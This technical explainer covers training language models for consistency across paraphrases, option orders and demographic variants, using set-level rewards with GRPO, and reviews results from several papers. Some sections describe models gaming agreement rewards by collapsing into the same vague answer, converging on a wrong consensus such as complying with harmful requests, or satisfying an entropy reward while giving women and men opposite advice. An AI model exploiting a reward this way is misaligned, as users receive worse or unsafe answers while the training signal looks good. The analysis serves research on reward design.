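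Hamid and colleagues reduce the amount of sampling by reusing answers. They sample more answers than one set needs and form many sets from them. Eight answers make 28 different pairs, whereas sampling 28 separate pairs would take 56 answers. A set's advantage is its score minus the average score of all the sets. An answer's marginal advantage is the sum of the advantages of all the sets that contain it, so answers that tend to appear in better sets become more likely. *Poly-EPO* uses the average instead of the sum. If every answer appears in the same number of sets, this only rescales the results. In both versions, the average update is proportional to the correct one.

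### From one prompt to several

All the answers in these sets come from one prompt, and most published work uses the sets to reward variety. *Poly-EPO*, for example, multiplies the average reward of a set by the variety of its reasoning strategies. *SPIRAL* (2026) is an exception, using a set-level reward without a variety term to train models to search for solutions and combine them. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes methods that reward agreement among answers to the same prompt, even when nobody knows the right answer, and extends the idea across languages.

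Rewarding agreement among answers to a single prompt would not help with Assistant B from the opening example. If B always does poorly on the same wording of each request, its repeated answers to any one wording agree perfectly. The set therefore has to contain answers to different wordings.

For m wordings x₁, …, xₘ, with one answer to each, the update is

(f(y₁, …, yₘ) − b) × [∇ log π(y₁ | x₁) + … + ∇ log π(yₘ | xₘ)].

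The only change is that each answer now has its own prompt. The derivation still works because the model samples the answers independently. Marginal advantages also still work if the developer samples the same number of answers to each wording. With unequal numbers, the constant factor would differ between wordings, and training would give some wordings more weight.

### An example with four rollouts

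Suppose a developer samples two answers to each of two paraphrases of a harmful request. The model refuses Paraphrase 1 once and complies once, and it refuses Paraphrase 2 both times. Pairing each answer to Paraphrase 1 with each answer to Paraphrase 2 makes four pairs. A pair scores 1 if the decisions match and 0 if they don't.

| Answer to Paraphrase 1 | Answer to Paraphrase 2 | Score | Score minus the average of 0.5 |
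| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | First refusal | 1 | +0.5 |
| Refusal | Second refusal | 1 | +0.5 |
| Compliance | First refusal | 0 | −0.5 |
| Compliance | Second refusal | 0 | −0.5 |

The refusal of Paraphrase 1 appears in the first two pairs, so its marginal advantage is +1. The compliance with Paraphrase 1 appears in the last two and gets −1. Each refusal of Paraphrase 2 appears in one matching pair and one mismatched pair, so both get 0. Training makes the model more likely to refuse Paraphrase 1. It doesn't change how the model responds to Paraphrase 2, because refusing and complying would each have matched half of the answers to Paraphrase 1.

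If every refusal is swapped for a compliance and vice versa, the scores and marginal advantages keep the same values, but the compliance with Paraphrase 1 now gets +1 and the refusal gets −1. Training then teaches the model to help with the harmful request in both wordings. An agreement reward doesn't measure which answer is right, so repeated training on it can lead to a wrong consensus.

The next table compares this reward with two others. One grades each answer separately and subtracts the average grade for that paraphrase. The other gives a pair one point only if both answers are acceptable. Each cell shows the advantages of the two answers to Paraphrase 1, first the one that matches the answers to Paraphrase 2 and then the one that doesn't. The answers to Paraphrase 2 have an advantage of 0 in every case.

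| Situation | Separate grades | Agreement | Both acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the matching answer is right | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Only the matching answer is wrong | −0.5, +0.5 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Either answer is acceptable | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the grader is reliable, the agreement reward pushes the model in the same direction as separate grades in the first row and in the opposite direction in the second. It adds something new only in the third row, where the grades are equal but the answers are still inconsistent. A reward that requires both answers to be acceptable never rewards agreement on a wrong answer, but in the second row it also gives no credit for the one correct refusal, because no pair passes.

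A developer can add separate grades and an agreement term together, but the result depends on their weights. In the second row, the grader's verdict prevails only if the agreement term has less than half the weight of the grades. This is a reason to keep the agreement term small when the grader is good, but a small term may not be enough to correct a poor grader.

### GRPO and the KL penalty

Many of the experiments on consistency use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. As Shen and colleagues explain, earlier methods trained a second network to estimate the baseline, and GRPO saves memory by comparing rollouts with one another instead. The model samples a group of G rollouts for one prompt, with rewards r₁, …, r_G, and each rollout's advantage is

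Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If six of eight rollouts refuse and score 1 each, and the other two comply and score 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each refusal therefore gets an advantage of about +0.58, and each compliance gets about −1.73.

GRPO then adjusts the model to maximize the average over the rollouts of

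min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ),

minus a penalty described below. The ratio ρᵢ is the rollout's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip function limits this ratio to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2 when ε is 0.2. Once a good rollout has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still brings no further gain from that batch.

Comparing rollouts within a group only shows which answers to one prompt earned more, so it does not in itself reward consistency across prompts. Suppose a model refuses one wording of a harmful request in all eight rollouts and complies with another wording in all eight. Even with a perfect grader, the rewards within each group are equal, so all 16 advantages are zero and the batch gives no signal to correct the inconsistency.

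Zheng and colleagues respond by calculating the mean and standard deviation over all versions of a question together. In this example, that would give every refusal +1 and every compliance −1. The shared mean is still only a baseline, so each reward still grades a single answer. A separate consistency reward directly rewards agreement between answers. In their experiments with Llama on MT-Bench, the shared calculation alone raised consistency from 80.6% to 84.2%, and the consistency reward alone raised it to 83.1%.

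GRPO can even make a model less consistent. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. If a reward model adds the same bonus to every answer under one prompt, GRPO cancels the bonus when it subtracts the mean. But if the reward model scores a warm tone higher for one group and a direct list higher for the other, GRPO trains the model to answer the two groups differently. In their experiments, ordinary GRPO widened the differences between groups on existing fairness tests.

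One of their remedies penalizes the squared gap between the average rewards of the two prompts. This objective is set-level because the effect of an answer to one prompt depends on how the model answers the other. Reward models usually learn by comparing answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer under one prompt would not affect how well a reward model fits its training data, but it would create a gap between two prompts whose answers are equally good. *WildReward* (2026) notes that most tests of reward models check how they rank competing answers, which does not establish whether scores are comparable across prompts. An agreement reward based on labels such as "refusal" avoids this problem, but it depends on accurate labels.

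To use a set-level reward with GRPO, a developer can replace Aᵢ with the marginal advantage and leave the rest of the method unchanged. That includes the KL penalty, which is

β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference model π_ref is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the cost of moving. If the reference model refused a prompt half the time and the current one refuses it 90% of the time, the divergence for that decision is

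0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37.

When β is 0.1, this change lowers the reward by about 0.037 points. The penalty reduces the model's drift toward strange answers that happen to score well.

The KL penalty matters more under a pure agreement reward, since nothing else keeps the model close to its earlier judgments. But it applies to each prompt separately, so if the reference model refuses one wording and answers another, making the two responses consistent increases the penalty. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* avoids this by setting β to zero for the prompts that contain the whole set of rules, where the verdicts need to change. It adds a different KL penalty on the single-rule prompts, which keeps the judge's verdicts on individual rules close to the originals while its overall verdicts change to fit them.

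## How are models rewarded for agreeing across paraphrases?

A bank's assistant may give different instructions to a customer who asks how to close a savings account and one who asks how to shut it down. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses this example to introduce Paraphrased Set GRPO (PS-GRPO), a form of GRPO that rewards an answer for resembling the model's answers to other wordings of the same question.

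The researchers used it to train Con-RAG, a retrieval-augmented generation system, in which a search program finds passages related to the question and a language model writes an answer from them. Rewording a question can change the passages, the model's response to the same passages, or both. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the passages found for two paraphrases overlapped by only 32.5% on average. Before training, a judging model rated 77.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's answer pairs as consistent when each paraphrase had its own search, and 88.5% when all paraphrases came with the same passages, so about half of the disagreement came from the search.

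### One round of PS-GRPO

1. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, writes *n* paraphrases of each question before training starts.
2. The model in training samples *g* rollouts for each paraphrase, using the passages found for that paraphrase.
3. Software compares each rollout with the rollouts for the other paraphrases. The average similarity is the rollout's reward.
4. GRPO normalizes the rewards within each paraphrase to get the advantages, then updates the model as usual.

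If oᵢⱼ is rollout j for paraphrase i, its reward is

rᵢⱼ = [1 / ((n − 1)g)] × Σ sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ),

where the sum covers every rollout m for every other paraphrase u, and sim is a measure of similarity. In the earlier example with four rollouts, with sim set to 1 for matching decisions and 0 otherwise, PS-GRPO's advantages equal the marginal advantages. In general, the two methods differ only in how they scale the advantages for each paraphrase.

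With five paraphrases and six rollouts for each, comparing every rollout with all 24 from the other paraphrases would take 720 comparisons per question. Using each comparison for both rollouts would halve the total, but it would still grow with the square of the number of rollouts. The researchers instead compare each rollout with one random rollout from each of three other paraphrases, which takes 90 comparisons. This leaves the average reward unchanged but makes individual rewards noisier. The noise seems to do little harm. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, judged consistency stayed between 59.3% and 60.5% whether each rollout had one comparison or 25.

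### What counts as similar?

Con-RAG measures similarity with BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared words and penalizes short answers. It uses BLEU-1, which counts single words, for short answers and BLEU-2, which also counts pairs of neighboring words, for long ones.

BLEU takes little compute, but it has the same weaknesses as the simpler word-overlap measure described earlier. Contradictory answers can score high, and refusals that are worded differently can score low. The researchers acknowledge that BLEU doesn't capture meaning and treat it as a rough signal.

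They also tried BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, on Natural Questions. Judged consistency was 60.1%, against 59.3% with BLEU, and judged accuracy was 60% against 59%. The answers shared fewer words, so the gain in consistency does not depend on the model repeating stock phrases. But BERTScore raised GPU power draw by 37%. The researchers thought a judging model would need too much computation to run on so many pairs.

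### Results by model

For short factual answers, the researchers added a second reward for words shared with the reference answer, gave the two rewards equal weight and dropped the KL penalty. The table shows results before and after training. HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2Wiki contain questions that require combining several facts. An exact match means the model gave only the reference answer. The last column also counts longer answers that contain it.

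| Questions | Model | Judged consistency | Exact match | Contains the reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.8% → 91.3% | 56% → 77% | 74% → 83% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 2.5 3B | 73.0% → 81.8% | 42% → 60% | 58% → 68% |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% → 73.6% | 37% → 45% | 42% → 48% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.6% → 78.2% | 20% → 36% | 37% → 38% |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2% → 72.3% | 8% → 23% | 12% → 25% |
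| MuSiQue | Qwen 2.5 3B | 49.5% → 70.1% | 4% → 27% | 9% → 28% |
| 2Wiki | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% → 77.8% | 28% → 39% | 37% → 40% |
| 2Wiki | Qwen 2.5 3B | 62.6% → 76.6% | 13% → 37% | 36% → 37% |

Consistency rose in every row. The exact-match gains are harder to interpret, because some of them come from changes in the form of the answers. On 2Wiki, Qwen seems to have mostly learned to leave out extra words, since its exact-match rate nearly tripled but the share of its responses that contained the right answer rose by only a point.

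Ordinary fine-tuning on the paraphrases and their reference answers came close to Con-RAG in several cases. On 2Wiki with Qwen, it also reached 37% exact match, with a judged consistency of 75.8%. But on TriviaQA with Llama, it cut exact match from 56% to 24%.

A test with Qwen on TriviaQA separated the two rewards.

| Reward | Judged consistency | Exact match | Contains the reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
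| No training | 73.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| Agreement only | 79.0% | 51.5% | 59.0% |
| Accuracy only | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Both | 81.8% | 60.0% | 68.0% |

The combination did best on all three measures. Agreement alone raised exact match by 9.5 points, but the last column suggests that most of that gain also came from changes in form.

Con-RAG's training on long answers used only the agreement reward and a small KL penalty, with no reference answers. On Natural Questions, Llama's judged consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, while its judged accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. The largest gain came where paraphrases led to very different passages, with consistency rising from 41.5% to 55.2%. On ELI5, a collection of questions that ask for simple explanations, Llama's consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and its accuracy from 74% to 78%.

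Qwen's judged accuracy on ELI5 rose much more, from 38% to 58%. But the untrained Qwen scored 52% when the researchers raised its temperature from 0 to 0.5, so training may account for little of the gain. The researchers report no error margins, and most of the accuracy figures are whole percentages, which suggests tests of about 100 questions. With 100 questions, the two-point drop on Natural Questions would be a net loss of two answers.

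They also compared PS-GRPO with ordinary GRPO that rewarded word overlap with a reference answer. On Natural Questions, ordinary GRPO reached 47.5% consistency and 52% accuracy, both below the untrained model's scores. They conclude that mutual agreement is a better training signal than a single reference. The comparison supports this for long answers, where a good answer can share few words with the reference, but they did not compare rewarding agreement with rewarding correctness as judged by a reliable grader.

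### Why accuracy might rise

The researchers offer two explanations for the gains in accuracy. First, training on several wordings teaches the model to respond to their shared meaning, much as training on cropped and flipped photographs helps an image classifier. Second, correct answers tend to recur across wordings and passages, while invented ones vary.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Morocco answers Rabat 40% of the time under every wording, and names each of six wrong cities 10% of the time. On average, a rollout with the answer Rabat matches 40% of the others, and one with a wrong city matches 10%. Rabat's average reward of 0.4 is above the overall average of 0.22, so training makes Rabat more likely even though the model was usually wrong. If the model had instead answered Marrakesh 40% of the time, the same training would have made that wrong answer more likely. The researchers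 accept that their method can produce consistent but wrong answers.

In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara (2026) used a similar average for several answers to a single prompt. On translation and summarization, the trained model did about as well as a slower method that generates many candidates for each request and picks the one most like the rest. This supports the idea that agreement can identify good answers, although it doesn't test agreement across reworded prompts.

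### Signs of collapse

A model can also earn the agreement reward by giving every question the same vague answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* lists several signs of this kind of collapse:

- The answers share more words while their judged consistency or accuracy falls.
- The answers get shorter or their vocabulary gets narrower.
- The model's answer probabilities move away from the reference model's quickly.

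On Natural Questions, the fine-tuned Llama model's word overlap rose from 14.2% to 37.1%, while its judged consistency fell from 53.2% to 36.2% and its accuracy fell from 61% to 22%.

If any of these signs appears, the researchers recommend raising β, the weight of the KL penalty. When reference answers are available, they advise adding an accuracy reward and setting β to 0. Without reference answers, they advise starting β at about 0.05 and choosing the final value by judged accuracy on a small set of separate questions. The training reward is unsuitable for choosing β because a weaker penalty always lets the model earn a higher reward.

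They also checked for collapse by testing models on questions from a different collection than the one used in training. A Llama model trained on Natural Questions kept the untrained model's 74% accuracy on ELI5 and raised consistency from 62.8% to 69.5%. Training on ELI5 and testing on Natural Questions raised consistency from 53.2% to 56.8% but lowered accuracy from 61% to 57%. Stock answers learned from one collection would probably have done much worse on the other.

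### Scoring one answer under every wording

Kim and Kang (2026), in *CPC-GRPO*, avoid comparing texts. They take an answer that the model wrote for one paraphrase and measure how probable the model finds that same answer under the others. The software feeds in the finished answer piece by piece and reads off the probability of each next piece. A simple formula for the idea, with x₁, …, xₙ as the paraphrases and y as an answer to xᵢ, is

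r(y) = [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ log π(y | xᵤ),

where the sum covers every paraphrase except xᵢ. An answer with a probability of 0.2 under each of the other wordings scores about −1.6. One with a probability of 0.01 under each scores about −4.6, however probable it was under its own wording. Leaving out the answer's own wording turned out to be important in their analyses.

The method needs neither reference answers nor a judge, and developers can save computation by scoring only the beginning of each answer. Kim and Kang tested it on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B and report strong gains on RobustAlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow reworded instructions. On science questions, algebra and programming, average performance was competitive with or better than that of the untrained models and other methods that need no reference answers.

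The reward still depends on the probabilities the model itself assigns to replies. A vague reply such as "It depends" may be fairly probable under any wording of the prompt, so this design also needs checks for collapse into such replies.

### Reordering the options

In the permutation-aware GRPO of Zheng and colleagues, the members of a set contain the same answer options in different orders. Their reward for each rollout is

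r = r_pre + λ × r_con.

The first term is mainly +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, with small adjustments for length and format. The second is +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. When the model compares two responses, the software pairs the model's rollouts across the two orders and checks whether they chose the same response. For four-option questions, the software uses five orders and finds the most common choice across all rollouts. A rollout agrees if it makes that choice, and a tie counts as disagreement for every rollout.

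The weight λ determines how much agreement can make up for an error. The table leaves out the adjustments for length and format.

| Rollout | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, agrees | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Right, disagrees | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, agrees | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, disagrees | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

At λ = 1, the value the researchers chose, a wrong choice that agrees earns as much as a right choice that disagrees. At λ = 2, the wrong choice earns more. Increasing λ from 1 to 2 raised Llama 3.1 8B's consistency on MT-Bench from 88.0% to 88.6% but lowered its accuracy from 77.6% to 76.5%.

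The next table gives their results for two other models, with consistency first and accuracy in brackets. GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Model and test | Untrained | Mainly rewarding correct choices | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 45.5% (43.9%) | 62.6% (50.4%) | 70.0% (60.1%) |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 48.2% (32.5%) | 63.2% (40.4%) | 72.4% (42.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench | 62.1% (55.4%) | 74.2% (61.4%) | 75.2% (59.4%) |
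| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 59.9% (40.4%) | 74.3% (53.2%) | 75.1% (54.1%) |

The full method added 7 to 9 points of consistency for the smaller model but only about one point for the larger. On JudgeBench, the larger model also lost two points of accuracy. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but handling sets specially may help less when a model is already good at the task.

The consistency did not always carry over to slightly different changes. In training, moving an option also changed its letter. On PreferenceBench, another test of comparing responses, the trained Llama model was 87.2% consistent when both position and letter changed, 62.8% when only the letters changed, and 66.9% when only the positions changed.

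### One solution for several questions

*CC-LEARN* (Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) groups questions that need the same reasoning about different facts. In one template, the question is whether two films are both documentaries that involve a given country. The model writes a short program for the template, and software runs it on six questions, such as one about Iraq and one about America. A second model looks up simple facts for the program and rejects any lookup that would take several steps.

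The reward for a program is

R = 0.2 × (correct answers) + (lookup score) − 0.1 × (questions with a rejected lookup).

The lookup score is −0.6 for a program with no lookups, 0 for one lookup and +0.6 for two or more, which encourages the model to break the question into steps. In a stricter version, the first term is 0 unless the program answers at least four of the six questions correctly. Four correct answers give 0.8.

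The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and counted a program as successful if it answered at least five of the six questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the success rate rose from 13.6% to 20.8% when training gave credit for each question, and to 22.0% when it used the threshold. The threshold version scored 0.4 to 1.2 points higher on four of five test sets and 0.6 points lower on the fifth. These differences are all smaller than the reported error margins, so the experiment does not show that the threshold helps.

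Neither version uses a set-level reward as defined earlier, because each score depends on one prompt and one program, even though software runs that program on six questions. The program applies the same steps to every question, so any remaining inconsistency must come from the lookups. A larger lookup model raised the success rate on HotpotQA from 29.0% to 42.8%, a much bigger difference than the threshold made.

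### From answering questions to refusing requests

None of these experiments measured refusals, and several features of refusals would change how the rewards work. The models were also fairly small, at 3 to 32 billion parameters.

The similarity measure is the easiest part to adapt. A judging model could label each rollout separately, as in the refusal tests described earlier. Con-RAG's training used six paraphrases with four rollouts each, so this would take 24 judgments per question, compared with 480 if a judge had to compare every pair of rollouts from different paraphrases in both directions. Labels would also avoid BLEU's problem with differently worded refusals.

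The argument that correct answers recur while mistakes scatter is much weaker for refusals. In the example about Morocco, Rabat won with 40% because the errors were spread over six cities. When a model wrongly answers harmful requests, all the errors have the same label, so a refusal rate of 40% would lose. A developer would need to start with a model that usually makes the right decision, or add a reward for correctness.

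Like ordinary GRPO, PS-GRPO cannot correct a very stable inconsistency. If Assistant B always refuses nine wordings of a request and always answers the tenth, comparing labels gives every rollout an advantage of zero.

Two of the other designs could help here. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule for four-option questions, the refusals would earn +1 for agreement, and the answers to the weak wording would earn −1. The shared average would be 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.6, so those answers would get an advantage of −3. But if a model answered nine wordings and refused the tenth, the same rule would train it to answer the tenth as well. Kim and Kang's update covers every pairing of an answer with a paraphrase, so it could make a refusal written for one wording more likely for another, even if the model never sampled a refusal for that other wording.

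Paraphrases for refusal training are also harder to check, because a harmful request has no short reference answer to anchor its meaning. For short factual questions, the Con-RAG researchers showed the paraphrasing model the reference answer to keep it from changing the question. When the model didn't see the answer, it turned a question about someone's nationality into one about ethnic background. On HotpotQA, the untrained Llama's exact-match rate was 37.0% on the original questions, 36.4% on paraphrases written with the answer in view and 27.4% on those written without it.

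The developer also needs different signs of collapse. If a model started refusing everything, its word overlap and judged consistency would both rise, so the contrast between them would disappear. Accuracy would reveal the problem only if the developer also tested harmless requests that the model should answer.

Con-RAG's results probably carry over best to assistants that explain a company's policy, since these also search documents and should give every customer the same facts. When an assistant instead decides individual cases, such as refund requests, the facts can differ between customers, and rewarding agreement makes sense only if those facts call for the same decision. Ye and colleagues' approach is closer to this task because it applies one procedure to different facts and scores each result for correctness. Even with a shared procedure, a refund assistant would still have to judge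 whether ten minutes of hot water counts as a working shower, and it might not judge this the same way each time.

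## How are models trained to treat people equally?

Con-RAG could reward answers for sharing words because its prompts were all paraphrases of the same question. Answers about two different people can give the same advice in slightly different words. A reference letter for Mary uses "she" where one for Mark uses "he", and a reward for matching text would penalize the difference. Demir and colleagues instead compare how good the two answers are.

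Their goal is counterfactual invariance. Let x and x′ be two versions of a prompt that differ only in a person's race or gender. Let Y be the model's answer and H(Y) everything in it that matters to the task: its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. The model is invariant if, for every possible h,

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′).

For example, if 30% of the answers to a man with a headache recommend seeing a doctor, about 30% of the answers to a woman with the same headache should too.

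Nobody has a general way to compute H for free text, so "Training language models to treat like cases alike with set-level rewards" uses a reward model's score as a stand-in. If that score depends only on H, two versions that produce the same behavior will get the same scores. But equal scores don't guarantee the same behavior. For example, a warm but vague answer for one person and a curt but expert answer for another could both score 7.

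### A reward model that reacts to the person

Another weakness of the stand-in is that its scores vary with the race and gender in the prompt. The researchers took answers that mentioned neither and had the Skywork reward model score each one under both versions of its prompt. The same text scored higher under the White version in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male version in 73.8%, by about 0.24 points on average in both cases.

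A constant advantage for White or male prompts would do no harm in training, because GRPO cancels it. But the size of the advantage also depended on which version of the prompt the answer was written for. Answers written for the male prompt scored 0.379 points higher under that prompt than under the female one, while answers written for the female prompt scored only 0.088 points higher under the male prompt. Half the difference between those figures, about 0.15 points, is a bonus for fitting an answer to the gender in the prompt. The equivalent bonus for race is about 0.09 points. GRPO doesn't cancel these bonuses, so it trains the model to tailor its answers to each group.

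### Four ways to link the two prompts

The researchers added four different corrections to ordinary GRPO:

- Response Matching penalizes differences between the probabilities that the model gives each next piece of text under the two prompts.
- Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average. Software first swaps words such as "she" and "he" to fit the other prompt.
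- Reward Expectation Matching is the penalty on the squared reward gap described earlier.
- Transformed Reward Expectation Matching makes the same comparison, but scores both sets of answers under one prompt at a time.

Response Matching is the strictest, since it penalizes even a change of pronoun. Reward Symmetrization doesn't penalize unequal scores. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

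Scores under different prompts have no common scale, so the last method compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. Suppose the answers written for women average 6 points under the female prompt, and the answers written for men, with the pronouns swapped, average 7. Any bonus attached to the prompt affects both averages, so the one-point gap must come from the answers. The software repeats the comparison under the male prompt and penalizes the square of each gap.

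### Results and costs

Demir and colleagues collected 2,582 pairs of prompts, 1,737 of which should get the same answer in both versions. A language model sorted the pairs using a policy written with domain experts. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts in which no person appears. The resulting model treated the groups alike but was not very helpful. In the main experiments, they then trained it on only the 1,737 pairs.

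Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful but less even-handed. It produced the largest gap between groups on a test of yes-or-no decisions, and three judging models gave its open-ended answers the lowest scores on every aspect. All four corrections reached similar general quality with less bias, and the transformed method got the highest judge scores.

"Training language models to treat like cases alike with set-level rewards" includes sample answers that illustrate its scores. When asked how to help a Black grandmother find a Medicare plan, the model trained with ordinary GRPO recommended "culturally competent" support and a search for a "Black Medicare navigator", but it gave general advice for a White grandmother. That pair of answers scored 46.88 out of 100, while the transformed method's pair scored 95.31. The model trained with Reward Symmetrization gave a man who asked about mortgages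 a neutral comparison, but told a woman that fixed rates were safer for women because of their lower average incomes and career interruptions.

None of the methods restored the even-handedness of the starting model. Before training, the reward model scored answers written for a group almost the same as answers swapped in from the other group. After training with the transformed method, it scored the group's own answers between 0.41 and 0.97 points higher, depending on the group.

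Each judge saw only one answer and imagined how it would change if the person's race or gender were different. A judge could therefore miss a plain, neutral answer that was shorter or less useful than the answer to the other version. The three judges gave identical scores on 81% of ratings of the starting model, but most of those ratings were near the top of the scale, and the chance-corrected agreement was only 0.26.

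Each run took about 30 hours on three large GPUs, and the researchers repeated it for four divisions of the data, or about 360 GPU-hours per method. The transformed method also needs two reward scores for every answer. In another test, the researchers added prompts where race or gender should affect the answer and applied the correction only to the other pairs. The judges still rated the model above ordinary GRPO, but the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as large as under ordinary GRPO, and the transformed method got fewer questions right where the groups should be treated differently.

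The word-swapping software changes only explicit labels, such as "female" or "Black", and leaves names as they are. Audits have found that names, stated race and dialect affect answers in different ways, so a model trained to ignore labels may still respond to names or dialect.

### Putting the constraint into the reward model

A developer can also try to correct the reward model before using it. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add fairness constraints while the reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people chose one over the other. The reward model's scores imply a probability that the chosen answer is the better one:

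p = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)).

A lead of one point gives a probability of 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Their version of demographic parity requires the average of p to be nearly the same for every group:

|average p for group i − average p for group j| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small tolerance. If the reward model averaged 0.88 on men's pairs and 0.73 on women's, the gap of 0.15 would violate a tolerance of 0.05.

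Their version of counterfactual fairness applies the same limit separately at each level of an attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age. It would compare young women with young men, and old women with old men. This still compares averages over different people, whereas the original definition compares a person's outcome with what it would have been if their gender were different. A third version, equalized odds, compares the groups separately on pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and on pairs it ranks wrongly.

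Training minimizes the usual prediction error plus a penalty for violating the chosen constraint. The researchers tested the resulting models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people. Its ambiguous questions don't give enough information to choose a person, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The table gives the bias score on those questions, with accuracy in brackets. A score of zero means no bias.

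| Model | Original model | With demographic parity | With counterfactual fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 (63.9%) | 6.81 (63.2%) | 10.55 (62.9%) |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 (42.1%) | 9.15 (46.6%) | 9.01 (45.9%) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.44 (59.0%) | 9.11 (59.2%) | 8.04 (58.9%) |

Bias fell in every case, with little loss of accuracy. But the answers in the last two columns are the ones the reward model scored highest. The first column shows the original language model, not a reward model trained without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from reward training in general.

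In a second test, the reward model picked one of ten answers that the language model had written. With Gemma, this cut toxicity to between 19% and 46% of its usual level, depending on the constraint. With the other two models, toxicity stayed above 90% of its usual level. Neither test involved training a language model on the new reward, so it is still unknown how much fairness would carry over to a model trained on it.

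Choi and colleagues offer a theorem for that step, which states that a model trained on the constrained reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error term. The proof assumes that smaller gaps in the reward always lead to smaller gaps in the trained model. That assumption is doubtful because the constraint covers only averages. A reward model that prefers different styles for women and men could still satisfy demographic parity exactly, and GRPO would pass those preferences on to the trained model.

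They also show that the KL penalty limits how much training can widen a gap. The gap can grow by at most the square root of twice the divergence. This limit is loose. In the earlier example, where a refusal rate rises from 50% to 90%, the divergence is 0.37 and the limit is 0.86, while the largest possible gap is 1.

### Equal entropy, different advice

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses a much cruder stand-in for equal treatment. The paper rewards a model when its answers to the male and female versions of a question have the same entropy, which measures how varied the symbols in a text are:

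H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the share of the text that symbol v makes up. A text that repeats one symbol has an entropy of zero, and a text that uses many symbols equally often has a high entropy. The researchers treat this as the amount of information in an answer. Their reward is a weighted sum of two parts, one for high entropy and one for a small gap between the two versions.

Suppose a model recommends these jobs to two equally qualified people:

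| Person asking | Recommended jobs |
| --- | --- |
| Man | surgeon, engineer, judge, pilot |
| Woman | nurse, cleaner, cashier, nanny |

If each word counts as a symbol, each makes up a quarter of its list. Both lists then have an entropy of −4 × ¼ × log₂(¼) = 2 bits, so the gap is zero and the pair earns the full reward for consistency. Counting letters instead doesn't solve the problem, because "Apply: surgeon, judge. Avoid: nurse, cleaner." and "Apply: nurse, cleaner. Avoid: surgeon, judge." contain the same letters and words but give opposite advice.

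The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on questions that real people had posted on forums about jobs and investments.

| Questions | Entropy before training, male and female | Entropy after training, male and female |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | 4.56 and 4.62 (p = 0.07) | 4.56 and 4.56 (p = 0.84) |
| Investment | 4.35 and 4.56 (p = 0.16) | 4.45 and 4.48 (p = 0.72) |

Neither gap was significant at the 5% level before training, so there may have been nothing to correct. The p-values were higher after training, but showing that training narrowed the gaps would require a test of the change itself.

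The results for individual questions are no more convincing. The gap widened on 23 of the 51 questions the paper lists. Three gaps were significant at the 5% level before training and two were afterwards. Chance alone would produce two or three. One of the original three was strong enough (p = 0.0005) to survive a correction for 51 tests, and it shrank after training. But a question about giving up a government pension for a raise went from almost no gap (p = 0.91) to a clear one (p = 0.0065).

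The questions come from an earlier study by the same researchers, *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025). It found that differences on individual questions tend to cancel out when averaged. An average gap near zero is therefore weak evidence that the training worked, even for entropy.

### Making the better answer worse

The gap on job questions closed because the women's figure fell from 4.62 to 4.56 while the men's stayed the same. If entropy did measure the quality of advice, the advice would have become worse for women and no better for men.

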